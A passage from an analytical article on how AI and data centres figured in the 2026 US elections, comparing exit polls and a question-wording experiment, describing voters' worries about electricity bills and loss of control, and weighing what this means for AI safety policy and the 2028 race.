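| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |
| AP voter poll | Were AI data centres crucial? | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Did candidates' positions on data centres influence you "a lot" or "some"? | 57% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Did they influence you at all? | 33% |
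| TrueDot | Were data centres the most important issue in your vote? | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove your vote? (AI) | 1% |

TrueDot's figures of 57 and 33 per cent come from an experiment. Its pollsters split the sample at random, asked half the voters directly how much the issue had influenced them, and first gave the other half the option of saying it had not. OpenAI paid for the survey and would have liked a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. NBC's 56 per cent also came from a direct question, so a wording that made "not at all" easier to choose would probably have lowered it considerably too.

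Even on NBC's figure, AI ranked behind other issues. Among the same voters, 90 per cent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran and 73 per cent immigration enforcement. AI seems to have had a small effect on a large minority of votes and to have decided very few. Reason points out that hardly anyone would have named data centres in 2024, and a rise from almost nothing to 3 per cent in two years is fast for any issue.

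### What the anger was about

Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres in TrueDot's poll, at 23 per cent, followed by harms from AI (15 per cent), strain on the grid (15 per cent) and water (13 per cent). Lundry argues that data centres were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against, and that this explains both the landslides and why AI ranked low as an issue.

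A second theme was control. In TrueDot's survey, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who named the facilities themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a *Newsweek* discussion reported by Mills that voters were angry because the world seemed "less and less in their control". Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared for careers they had just begun. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they were for surveillance.

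Almost none of this is support for AI safety in the sense its advocates mean. The 15 per cent who mentioned AI harms are the most likely supporters, but they could have meant fake videos or lost jobs as easily as catastrophe. A township's ban on large data centres also does not restrict the models that companies run elsewhere.

Still, the anger is relevant to safety policy. Voters told Cygnal that Democrats should crack down on AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford thought that AI executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's unease about data centres. Politicians can now expect little punishment for voting for audits or incident reports, which was much less certain when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But voters did not ask for those rules in particular, and a cheap electricity deal might satisfy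 many of them.

### Towards 2028

The closest polling on what voters will want next is a TrueDot question about Washington's priorities for 2027, in which data centres got 10 per cent, the economy 38 per cent and grocery costs 27 per cent. In research reported in June, the Democratic analyst David Shor's firm found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. If both trends hold, AI will be a significant issue in the 2028 presidential race without being the main one, though a serious accident could change that quickly.

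Democrats think the issue now favours them. An exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave them a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Climate Power had an interest in that result, but it fits the CBS finding that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. Flaherty told the Associated Press that voters had not known which party to trust at the start of the campaign, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. Tomorrow Together is spending an initial $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about AI before 2028 (ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026)).

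None of the other groups plans to leave either. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says that "2028 will show who actually cares". Brad Carson of Public First told Politico "We showed our might", but that overstates the group's success, since its biggest bet lost and so did most of the Republicans it backed.

A Democratic advantage is awkward for advocates who have tried to keep AI safety out of party politics. Public First spent money on Republicans for that reason, but few of them are now in office. But most Republican voters also oppose data centres near them, and some Republican politicians have broken with Trump over AI, most notably Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, whom many expect to run for president again. A Republican primary with a candidate who wants limits on AI would better test whether the issue can win support in both parties than anything on the ballot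 in 2026.
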